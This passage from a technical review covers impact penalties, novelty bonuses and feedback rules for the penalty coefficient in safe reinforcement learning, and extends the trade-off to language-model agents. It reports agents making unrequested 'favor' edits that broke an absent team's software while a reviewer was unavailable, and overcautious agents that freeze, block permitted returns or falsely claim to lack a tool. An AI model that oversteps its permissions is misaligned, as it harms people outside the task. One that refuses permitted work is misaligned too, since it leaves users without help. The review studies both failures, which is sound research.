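Here Δ is the current cost minus the limit, I is the running sum of these differences (never below zero), and ∂ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the three constants K. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the basic rule.

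Suppose the limit is 25, K_P and K_D are 0.1, and K_I is 0.01. If the cost rises from 20 to 24, the basic rule leaves λ at zero because the agent is still within its limit. The PID rule adds −0.1 for being one unit below the limit and +0.4 for the rise, so λ is 0.3. If the cost instead falls from 45 to 30, the proportional part shrinks from 2.0 to 0.5 while the running sum is still growing. This eases the penalty somewhat before the agent overshoots.

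On a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, the proportional term damped the oscillations, and the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. Proportional control also reduced total violations over a wide range of K_I in all four environments where Stooke and colleagues tested this. But *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and the basic rule, even after a lot of tuning. On one driving task, the average cost during training was lower with PID (13.7 against 16.7), but the cost that only 1% of episodes exceeded was higher (83 against 64).

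A novelty bonus makes λ harder to control because the right value changes as the bonus fades. Stooke and colleagues note that the balance between reward and cost can shift considerably within one training run. In the vase example, the λ needed to prevent breakage falls from 1.9 to 0.9 as a bonus of 1 disappears. With a limit of 0.2 and η = 0.1, λ takes 50 harmless episodes to fall that far. If the bonus fades in ten episodes, the penalty stays too high for about another 40.

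They suggest rescaling the penalty's effect on each policy update so that it equals the reward's effect when λ = 1. With this change, agents learned in nearly the same way whether the researchers multiplied rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. If most of the reward were a fading novelty bonus, the rescaling would shrink the penalty's effect as the bonus faded. That should help prevent a freeze, but until feedback raised λ again, it would also weaken protection against a shortcut whose reward doesn't fade.

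### Does feedback beat a fixed coefficient?

Ray and colleagues argued against fixed penalties when they introduced Safety Gym, but they compared adaptive penalties only with no penalty and with constrained policy optimization (CPO). CPO recalculates the coefficient from scratch at each update. The table averages their results over 18 tasks with three runs each. Every figure is relative to penalty-free PPO, a standard learning algorithm. TRPO is an older algorithm of the same family.

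| Method | Reward | Violation at the end | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO, adaptive λ | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO, no penalty | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, adaptive λ | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The adaptive penalties brought the agents close to the limit by the end of training, but the agents lost most of their reward. With the four-legged robot, the reward was 0.00 for PPO and 0.05 for TRPO, although robots trained without a penalty learned to move well. This looks a lot like paralysis, but the robots may have failed to learn to walk safely. Over all of training, the agents also caused about a quarter as much harm as agents without a penalty. Ray and colleagues write that standard methods that discard old experience have to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

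Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) later compared feedback rules directly with fixed coefficients in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a newer suite of the same kind. For each task, they tried 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, with ten runs per value, and picked the one that best matched a given cost limit. They then trained agents with the basic feedback rule and with a PID rule whose derivative term was switched off. They used two cost limits per task, which gave 16 comparisons.

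| Method | Highest reward within the limit | Average cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed λ | 2 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Basic feedback | 7 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| PID without derivative | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(In the remaining comparison, all three methods exceeded the limit.)

Feedback therefore did at least as well as a search that took 250 runs per task. Some of the violations were tiny, such as a cost of 25.48 against a limit of 25, so the right-hand column understates how reliable the methods were. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is best overall, because the ranking changes with the limit even on the same task. They tried only one setting of the PID constants.

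The averages also hide large differences between runs. For a simulated four-legged walker with a speed limit, the best fixed λ gave an average reward of −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, while the PID rule gave 3,332 with a standard deviation of 73. Since a single run can exceed a limit that the average meets, Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need. Their figures come from the last 5% of training, so they don't show how much harm each method allowed before then.

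### Penalties that start earlier or later

With the basic rule, λ can be zero until the agent breaks its limit. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a penalty that grows as the agent approaches the limit. Far from the limit, the penalty acts like a λ of 1/(τ × the remaining allowance), where τ is a constant. With τ = 2, the effective λ is 0.05 when the agent is 10 units below its limit, 0.5 at 1 unit below, and 2 at 0.25 units below.

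From there on, the effective λ stays at 2 even if the agent goes over the limit, whereas a Lagrange multiplier would keep rising. If a shortcut plus its novelty bonus is worth more than 2 per unit of impact, this penalty won't stop the agent. Yang and colleagues also add an exploration bonus, but the agent receives it only when it is near the limit and its policy is moving toward lower cost. Unlike an ordinary novelty bonus, it gives the agent no reason to break the vase.

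In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) penalize the agent only if its total cost for the episode goes over a limit. The agent can see how much cost it has built up so far. Suppose an agent can open several doors in an episode and the limit is 0.5. The first five doors would carry no penalty, but breaking a vase would immediately take the total over the limit. Any λ above 1 would protect the vase, and even a very high λ would not stop the agent from opening up to five doors.

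This would remove the upper limit on λ that caused the freeze, as long as the agent has correct impact scores. An untrained model that gives every move a score of 1 would still freeze the agent. Jiang and colleagues also use feedback to adjust λ, multiplying it by 0.95 whenever the highest cost in the last few episodes is within the limit. Fourteen reductions roughly halve λ. They set a minimum value but never raise λ, so the minimum has to be high enough to prevent any damage that becomes attractive late in training.

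### A rule that needs some harm

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust λ after every step and prove a limit on the average harm. The designer defines a loss between 0 and 1 for each step and a target for its average. If a larger λ means more caution, the rule is

λ ← λ + κ(loss − target)

where κ is the step size. With a target of 5% and κ = 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a safe step lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 safe steps to cancel one loss, so λ stays level only if the agent causes harm once in every 20 steps. If the agent causes none, λ falls by 0.5 every 100 steps until harm becomes worthwhile again. Without a floor, λ could even become negative, and the agent would then earn reward for having an impact.

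A target of zero doesn't solve this. A safe step would leave λ unchanged and a loss would raise it, so λ could never fall. If a few early accidents raised λ enough to freeze the agent, it would stay frozen even if it later had an accurate impact model.

The proof requires the agent's choices to be *eventually safe*. There must be a value λ_safe such that, if λ stays at or above it for K steps, the average loss over those steps is no higher than the target. The average loss after t steps is then at most

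target + ((λ_safe − starting λ)/κ + K)/t

If λ starts at 0 and λ_safe is 2, with κ = 0.1 and K = 1, the second term is 21/t. The guarantee limits the average loss to 0.26 after 100 steps and 0.052 after 10,000. A larger κ reduces the extra harm at the start but makes λ less steady.

The proof makes no assumption about how the environment behaves, so a novelty bonus can fade at any speed without breaking the guarantee. λ_safe only has to be high enough for the largest bonus the agent could receive. The condition fails where doing nothing is dangerous, as for a car on a highway, because no λ makes the agent safe there.

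Lekeufack and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated robot crossing an area full of pedestrians, whose movements were recorded from real people. The robot crossed faster than one using an older method that reacts to uncertainty in all the predicted paths. It avoided collisions if κ was large enough, but when κ was near zero, the penalty for getting close to people hardly grew and the robot hit them.

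Coming too close to a person is a suitable loss for this rule because the robot can learn from a near miss, but breaking a vase is unsuitable because once in every 20 steps is far too often. A designer could instead define the loss as an early warning, such as brushing against a vase without moving it, so that harmless events provide the feedback. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) has since used the conformal rule to set λ for a penalty modeled on AUP.

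### Feedback for the bonus

Feedback can also set the bonus coefficient, β. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) do this in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* with a method called EIPO (Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization). It trains one policy on the task reward alone and another on the task reward plus the bonus, and requires the second policy to earn as much task reward as the best possible policy would.

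Nobody knows that best possible reward in advance, so the program uses the current task-only policy for comparison. The mixed policy maximizes

(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

α rises, reducing the weight of the bonus, when the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, and falls when it earns more. The bonus has a weight of 1/(1 + α) relative to the task reward, which is a half at α = 1 and a fifth at α = 4.

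Chen and colleagues used a small maze with the task reward at the top and, at the bottom, a corridor containing objects that kept changing position. An agent with a constant bonus wasted its time in the corridor. With EIPO, α fell for about the first half million steps, while the agent was exploring, and rose after about a million, once it had found the task reward.

They then compared methods on 61 Atari games, using the random network distillation bonus of Burda and colleagues. An agent with a constant bonus had a 49% chance of outscoring an agent with no bonus, so the bonus made no difference overall. With EIPO, the chance was 65%. EIPO also had a 59% chance of beating a bonus that decayed on a preset schedule. In most games α rose during training, but in some it fell, which means the agent needed more exploration late in training. A schedule that only lowers the bonus can't provide that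 increase. The gains were less consistent with a different type of bonus.

These scores measure only task reward. If breaking a vase doesn't lower the task reward, it has no effect on α, so EIPO doesn't limit that kind of harm during exploration or afterwards.

Adding an impact penalty to EIPO would not be simple. Suppose the designer subtracts the penalty from the task reward. Before either policy finds the goal, the task-only policy does nothing and scores 0, while the exploring policy opens doors and scores below 0. Because exploration appears to lower the task reward, EIPO reduces the weight of the bonus, which makes a freeze more likely.

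If the designer instead groups the penalty with the bonus, the penalty becomes weaker relative to the task reward as α rises. At α = 4, the shortcut through the vase is worth 4.5 instead of 0.9, so λ would have to exceed 4.5 to prevent it. It is probably safer to give λ its own feedback rule, based on measured impact, and to leave the penalty out of the comparison that sets α.

### Keeping novelty out of the final policy

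A designer can avoid some of this balancing by training two policies. The first explores with the novelty bonus and collects experience. The second, which the designer deploys, learns from the same experience using only the task reward and the impact penalty. In the vase example, the second policy needs a λ above 0.9 throughout training, however large the bonus is.

The exploring policy still acts in the same room. It breaks vases for their novelty unless it has a penalty, which can make it freeze as a single policy would. Separate policies therefore limit harm only after exploration, unless the designer also constrains the explorer. Limiting harm only then may be enough if the agent explores only in a simulator.

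Learning from another policy's experience is also difficult if the two behave very differently. Chen and colleagues tested a version of the method from *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* that keeps the explorer close to the task policy. On games where a novelty bonus normally helps, it scored 1.5 times as much on average as an agent with no bonus, while EIPO scored 436 times as much. A few games with very large gains dominate these averages. The constraint may have stopped the explorer from finding the rewards that were hardest to reach.

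Another approach keeps one policy but changes the bonus so that it doesn't affect which policy is best. In principle, a designer can do this by following each bonus with a larger deduction later in the episode, to make up for discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 followed ten steps later by a deduction of 1.106 has a total discounted value of zero. The agent is attracted to a new state at first but gains nothing from it overall.

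In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) tested a conversion called Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) with three types of bonus in gridworld mazes. On the hardest maze, where the agent had to find a key and unlock a door, it learned the task in four of ten runs with an ordinary count-based bonus and in six with the converted version. On a smaller maze of the same kind, agents learned more slowly with the converted bonuses than with the ordinary ones. In a room where the agent had to open two doors in order, two of the three converted bonuses each led to a near-optimal policy in seven of ten runs, while agents with no bonus reached one in eight of ten.

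They also measured how far the final behavior differed from that of agents trained without a bonus, by comparing how often the agents visited each position. Across four mazes and three bonuses, the conversion brought behavior closer to that of the no-bonus agents in five cases and moved it further away in seven. This is consistent with the theory, because a maze can have several equally good routes and some agents had not learned the best policy. But a guarantee about the best policy may not help much in predicting what a trained agent will do.

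Villalobos-Arias and colleagues did not include a penalty. In theory, with a converted bonus, λ would only need to be large enough to outweigh the task reward, as with separate policies. But an agent that has not yet learned about the later deduction can still break a vase for the immediate bonus, so converting the bonus would not limit harm during exploration.

An agent that has learned about the deduction has the opposite problem. The bonus for opening a door now adds up to zero, so even a small penalty outweighs it. If the agent has not found the task reward by then, it does better by leaving the door shut.

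## Do language-model agents face the same trade-off?

The agents described so far learned from scratch in mazes, games and simulators. A *language-model agent* starts with a model already trained on a large amount of text. A program runs the model in a loop and lets it call *tools*, such as a search engine, a file editor or a payment system. The agent can delete files or spend money by mistake, so the case for penalizing side effects is strong.

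Researchers have tested novelty bonuses and harm penalties on language models separately, but apparently never together. The bonus experiments used tasks where the model could do no damage, and the main penalty experiment did not train the model.

### A bonus capped by the task reward

In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to solve math problems by rewarding correct final answers. Models trained this way often settle too early on a few kinds of solution. The researchers first tried counting similar solutions, but their method put most solutions into the same few groups, so the counts were a poor measure of novelty. They then gave larger bonuses to answers whose words the model had assigned a low probability.

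Nonsense is surprising too, so they capped the bonus at a fraction of the task reward:

total reward = r + β · min(|r|/κ, α · b)

Here r is the task reward, b is the surprise, α is a scaling factor and κ sets the cap. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with β = 1 and κ = 4. A surprising correct answer earns up to 1.25, and a surprising wrong answer earns at most −0.75. As long as β is smaller than κ, the surprise bonus cannot make a negative reward positive.

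In the door-and-vase example, this cap would protect the vase but freeze the agent. Suppose r includes the impact penalty and the agent has not found a task reward. Opening the door then has an r of −0.1λ, and breaking the vase has an r of −λ. The bonus can cancel at most a quarter of either penalty, so the two actions are worth at most −0.075λ and −0.75λ. Curiosity alone would never lead the agent to do either, however small λ was. The cap works for math because the model can already find some rewards. Before this training, it solved 23% of the problems in one of the test sets.

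Dai and colleagues also compared ways of lowering β. The model's average score on four sets of math problems was 48.2 both without a bonus and with a constant β. It was 48.7 when β fell in a straight line, 49.7 when β fell along a smooth curve, and 50.6 when β stayed high early on and then dropped abruptly. With a fixed impact penalty, an abrupt drop could freeze an agent that had not yet found the task reward.

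Another of their bonuses fades without a schedule. Several predictors estimate the reward an answer will earn, each trained on a different sample of the data, and the bonus is the spread of their estimates. The spread shrank steadily during training as the model produced more familiar answers, but it was still larger for questions from other datasets than for the training questions. Like a count-based bonus, it fades more in familiar situations than in unfamiliar ones.

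### Does a pretrained agent need a novelty bonus?

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions by searching a small set of paragraphs. The hardest questions need two searches, with the second depending on what the first finds. The agent earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer. In one version, it also earned 0.1 for retrieving a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the same training batch had retrieved.

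Zhai and colleagues gave each agent 64 attempts at each of 100 hard questions. The agent trained without the bonus answered 81 of them correctly at least once, compared with 78 for the agent trained with it and 77 for the original model. They write that the bonus does not appear necessary, but they call the result indicative because the bonus run stopped at step 700 of 1,000. The agent without the bonus had also reached only 78 at step 850, so shorter training could explain the whole difference.

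A better reason to doubt that this agent needed a bonus is that the original model already explored. It tried an average of 40 different search sequences in 64 attempts at a question, and about 36% of its attempts at these questions were correct. An agent that finds the task reward this often is unlikely to freeze as the MysteryPath agents did, unless the penalty is large enough to outweigh the reward.

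The experiment provides little evidence about fading bonuses. Its bonus was based on comparing only 16 attempts at a time, eight at each of two questions, so an agent could earn it late in training for a search it had made many times before.

### Penalizing harmful favors

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, put two agents in a shared code repository, each with its own task and permission to edit only its own files. A reviewer was supposed to handle any other change. When the reviewer became unavailable, agents often edited their own files to help each other, although they were not instructed to and the helper earned nothing for it. The researchers call these edits *favors*. In their main tests, the other agent had directly asked for about half of them.

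In the *trap* tasks, the obvious edit broke software belonging to a team that was not present. A safe edit was always possible, such as raising a limit for one service instead of for everyone.

The researchers tried to reduce the harm with a penalty and two kinds of feedback. Basic feedback listed the tests that had failed after the previous task and the files responsible. Detailed feedback also identified the exact change that caused each failure. The last two columns below follow from the first two.

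| Condition | Tasks with a favor | Share of favors that did harm | Tasks with a harmful favor | Tasks with a safe favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% | 44% |
| Harm penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% | 54% |
| Basic feedback | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21% | 62% |
| Detailed feedback | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% | 69% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favors. Agents did fewer favors overall but more safe ones, so in many cases they must have switched to a safer edit instead of refusing. The penalty still stopped some useful work. In one task, an agent without the penalty made a safe change to how long a service kept its logs. With the penalty, the agent approved the same change but never made it, and its colleague kept asking the absent reviewer.

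Agents given detailed feedback did about as much harm as agents given the penalty, but they provided much more safe help. This makes sense because an agent that knows which line broke which test can look for another way to help, while losing points mainly gives it a reason to be careful.

The "penalty" was a scoring rule in the agents' instructions. Agents earned 10 points for each test their own work passed, and everyone lost 10 points for each failed test of an absent team. After each task, the agents saw how many points they had lost and how many tests had failed, so this condition also included some feedback. The researchers did not train the model on these points. They tested one penalty size on one model, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, in 20 runs of ten tasks.

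### A penalty in a prompt is not a penalty in training

Models do not always respond to a penalty in their instructions. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost P points and declining to answer scored 0. If a model is right with probability c, answering scores c − (1 − c)P points on average, so the model should answer only if c is at least P/(1 + P). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100.

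The models kept answering almost every question, even very hard ones with a penalty of 100. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference. On the hardest set, GPT-5-mini reported an average confidence of 67%. At penalties of 10 or more, its choice to answer or decline matched the best choice for its stated confidence only 26% of the time.

In training, the program subtracts the penalty from the reward and adjusts the model's weights. After enough updates, actions that lose reward become less likely, even if the model can't explain the rule. A penalty written in a prompt works only if earlier training taught the model to act on such text. A high enough λ in training will eventually stop an agent from acting, but raising the number in a prompt from 10 to 100 may change nothing. Feedback rules that raise λ when harm exceeds a limit work only if a higher λ makes the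 agent more careful, so they could fail when the penalty exists only in the prompt.

Several differences could explain why the agents in the favor experiment did respond. They used a newer model and saw their losses after every task. They could also avoid the penalty by making a safer edit, whereas the models answering questions could avoid it only by giving up the chance of a point.

Wang and colleagues also had a program decide whether to answer, by applying the threshold to each model's reported confidence. This improved the average score of all ten models on the hardest questions. GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale where declining every question scores 0. Because the model was overconfident, it would have done slightly better by never answering, even with the correct rule.

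### Rules about what an agent can undo

Developers can likewise put a check between an agent's decision to call a tool and the call itself. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built one for customer-service agents in *POLAR*. For each tool that changes something, a person records in advance how to undo the change. The program scores this undo method from 0 to 1 and blocks any call that scores below 0.80.

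An action scores close to 1 if it can be undone exactly, less if undoing it leaves a loss, such as a cancellation fee, and 0 if it can't be undone or has effects outside the system. Suppose the person is 0.95 confident in a recorded undo that leaves a loss of 0.1. The action scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.1), or 0.855, so the call goes ahead. If undoing an action takes several steps, its score is that of the lowest-scoring step.

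*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes and cites relative reachability as an earlier form of the idea.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore a saved state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
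| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | No recovery is possible, as with a message someone has read | Never act without authorization |

These rules remove the need to weigh impact against reward. A large enough task reward or novelty bonus can outweigh an impact penalty, but it cannot unblock a call. So the designer doesn't have to adjust the rule as a bonus fades, although the bonus could still affect which permitted calls the agent prefers. The program also doesn't have to learn from accidents which actions are harmful.

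However, the classes don't reflect the size of the harm. Deleting one unimportant file without a backup is in the same class as deleting a company's records. Krakovna and colleagues rejected the simplest measure of irreversibility for the same reason. Waghmare and Sufi therefore want developers to assess severity separately.

### Where the rules still block useful work

Many legitimate requests require irreversible actions. A strict rule against such actions would stop an agent from breaking eggs for an omelette. Kang and colleagues' program had a similar problem in a simulated shop, where it most often blocked returns and exchanges because it classed them as having outside effects. One of the stronger models, gpt-oss-120B, scored 0.455 there without the program and 0.213 with it.

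Across six models and three types of business, the program raised the average score in only 8 of 18 combinations. The largest gains, 0.11 to 0.18, went to four weaker models handling airline requests. Those gains may have come from blocking calls in general. In a separate airline test, the full program gained 0.080, while a version that accepted only exact undos gained 0.087. The airline tools had no exact undos on record, so that version blocked nearly every change. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show whether either version prevented harm.

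Choosing the threshold of 0.80 is much like choosing λ, because developers still have to decide how much caution they want, even though they no longer express it in units of reward. Among logged airline decisions with at least one possible undo, all would pass a threshold of 0.50, 37% would pass 0.80 and 18% would pass 0.85.

Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, an agent asks a person before most risky calls, so the main drawback is interruptions. They replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where the rules would have paused the agent. They could identify the action responsible in 29 successful attacks. The rules would have paused all 29, while a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes would have paused 18. The other 11 would have been paused only because the rules treat web access as a possible way to leak data.

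The more detailed classification would have triggered 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs, nine more than the simpler rule. The agent originally succeeded in 770 of those runs, but only 119 of them would have finished without an interruption. The more detailed classification caught more attacks in this test but did not save people any work.

Unknown tools go into R4 by default, much as an untrained impact model scores every new move as irreversible. But the language-model agent doesn't have to stay stuck if a person is available to approve the call or classify the tool.

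In the favor experiment, Choudhury and colleagues told agents to make only the changes their own tasks needed. Favors stopped completely, but no agent that depended on another's file finished its task. In a separate test with the reviewer always available, agents again did no favors, and those that needed help succeeded 93% of the time.

Rules can also allow damage if the recorded undo doesn't work as expected. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let someone else change it, and then restored the saved copy. Restoring the copy reversed the agent's edit but also erased the other person's work.

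### Small agents that learned to do too little

Training can produce excessive caution even without a numerical penalty. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained small models on 20,977 examples of tool use, of which 1,751 contained stock refusals, such as a claim that the agent had no suitable tool. On a standard test of tool calls, one model's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 31.4%, often because it claimed not to have a tool it had just received. Removing such examples brought accuracy back to 84.8%. The overcautious model still succeeded 99% of the time on office tasks like those in its training, so testing only on familiar tasks would have missed the problem.

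They then tried to teach models when to decline by removing the necessary tool from a tenth of the office tasks. One model, Falcon3-3B, almost stopped using unfamiliar shopping tools. Like a paralyzed gridworld agent that breaks no vases, it committed no safety violations, but its average number of tool calls per task fell from 6.20 to 0.01 and its success rate fell from 35% to 17%.

Making fewer calls did not always make an agent safer. With the same training, the larger Qwen3-4B also made fewer calls in the shop, but it made more purchases, cancellations and refunds without confirmation, up from 24 to 42 in 547 tasks. The version of this model that made the fewest of these unconfirmed calls, 5, had been trained to prefer good actions over bad ones in matched pairs. It completed 67% of the tasks, compared with 84% for a version trained only on good examples.

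Reluctance to act spread to unfamiliar tools more easily than the habit of asking first. Before this training, Qwen3-4B made only 7 unconfirmed calls of this kind in the shop. Training on office tasks, which included examples of asking for confirmation, raised the number to 24. A designer therefore can't assume that caution learned with one set of tools will apply to another, or take the intended form.

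### What carries over from the gridworlds

The same trade-off should apply to any agent trained on a task reward plus a bonus minus a penalty. Pretraining probably shortens the period when a fading bonus can leave a language-model agent frozen, because the model can often find the task reward without a bonus.

Penalty coefficients from these experiments can't be reused for language-model agents. In the AUP gridworlds, a λ of 0.67 weighs changes in auxiliary goals against a reward of 1, which has no clear equivalent for failed software tests or sent emails. For some tasks, there may be no workable value. In one SafeLife task, raising λ made agents useless before it made them much safer. Nobody seems to have measured how a language-model agent's usefulness and safety change as the penalty increases.

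The combination of a fading novelty bonus and an impact penalty is untested in language-model agents. A test could use a simulated company where some tool calls are irreversible. Researchers would reward the agent for trying unfamiliar calls, let that bonus fade, and train separate agents with different values of λ. They would need to record the damage each agent does during training and when it stops using its tools. Some runs should start with tasks the model almost never solves, because an agent that already earns the task reward may never depend on the bonus.
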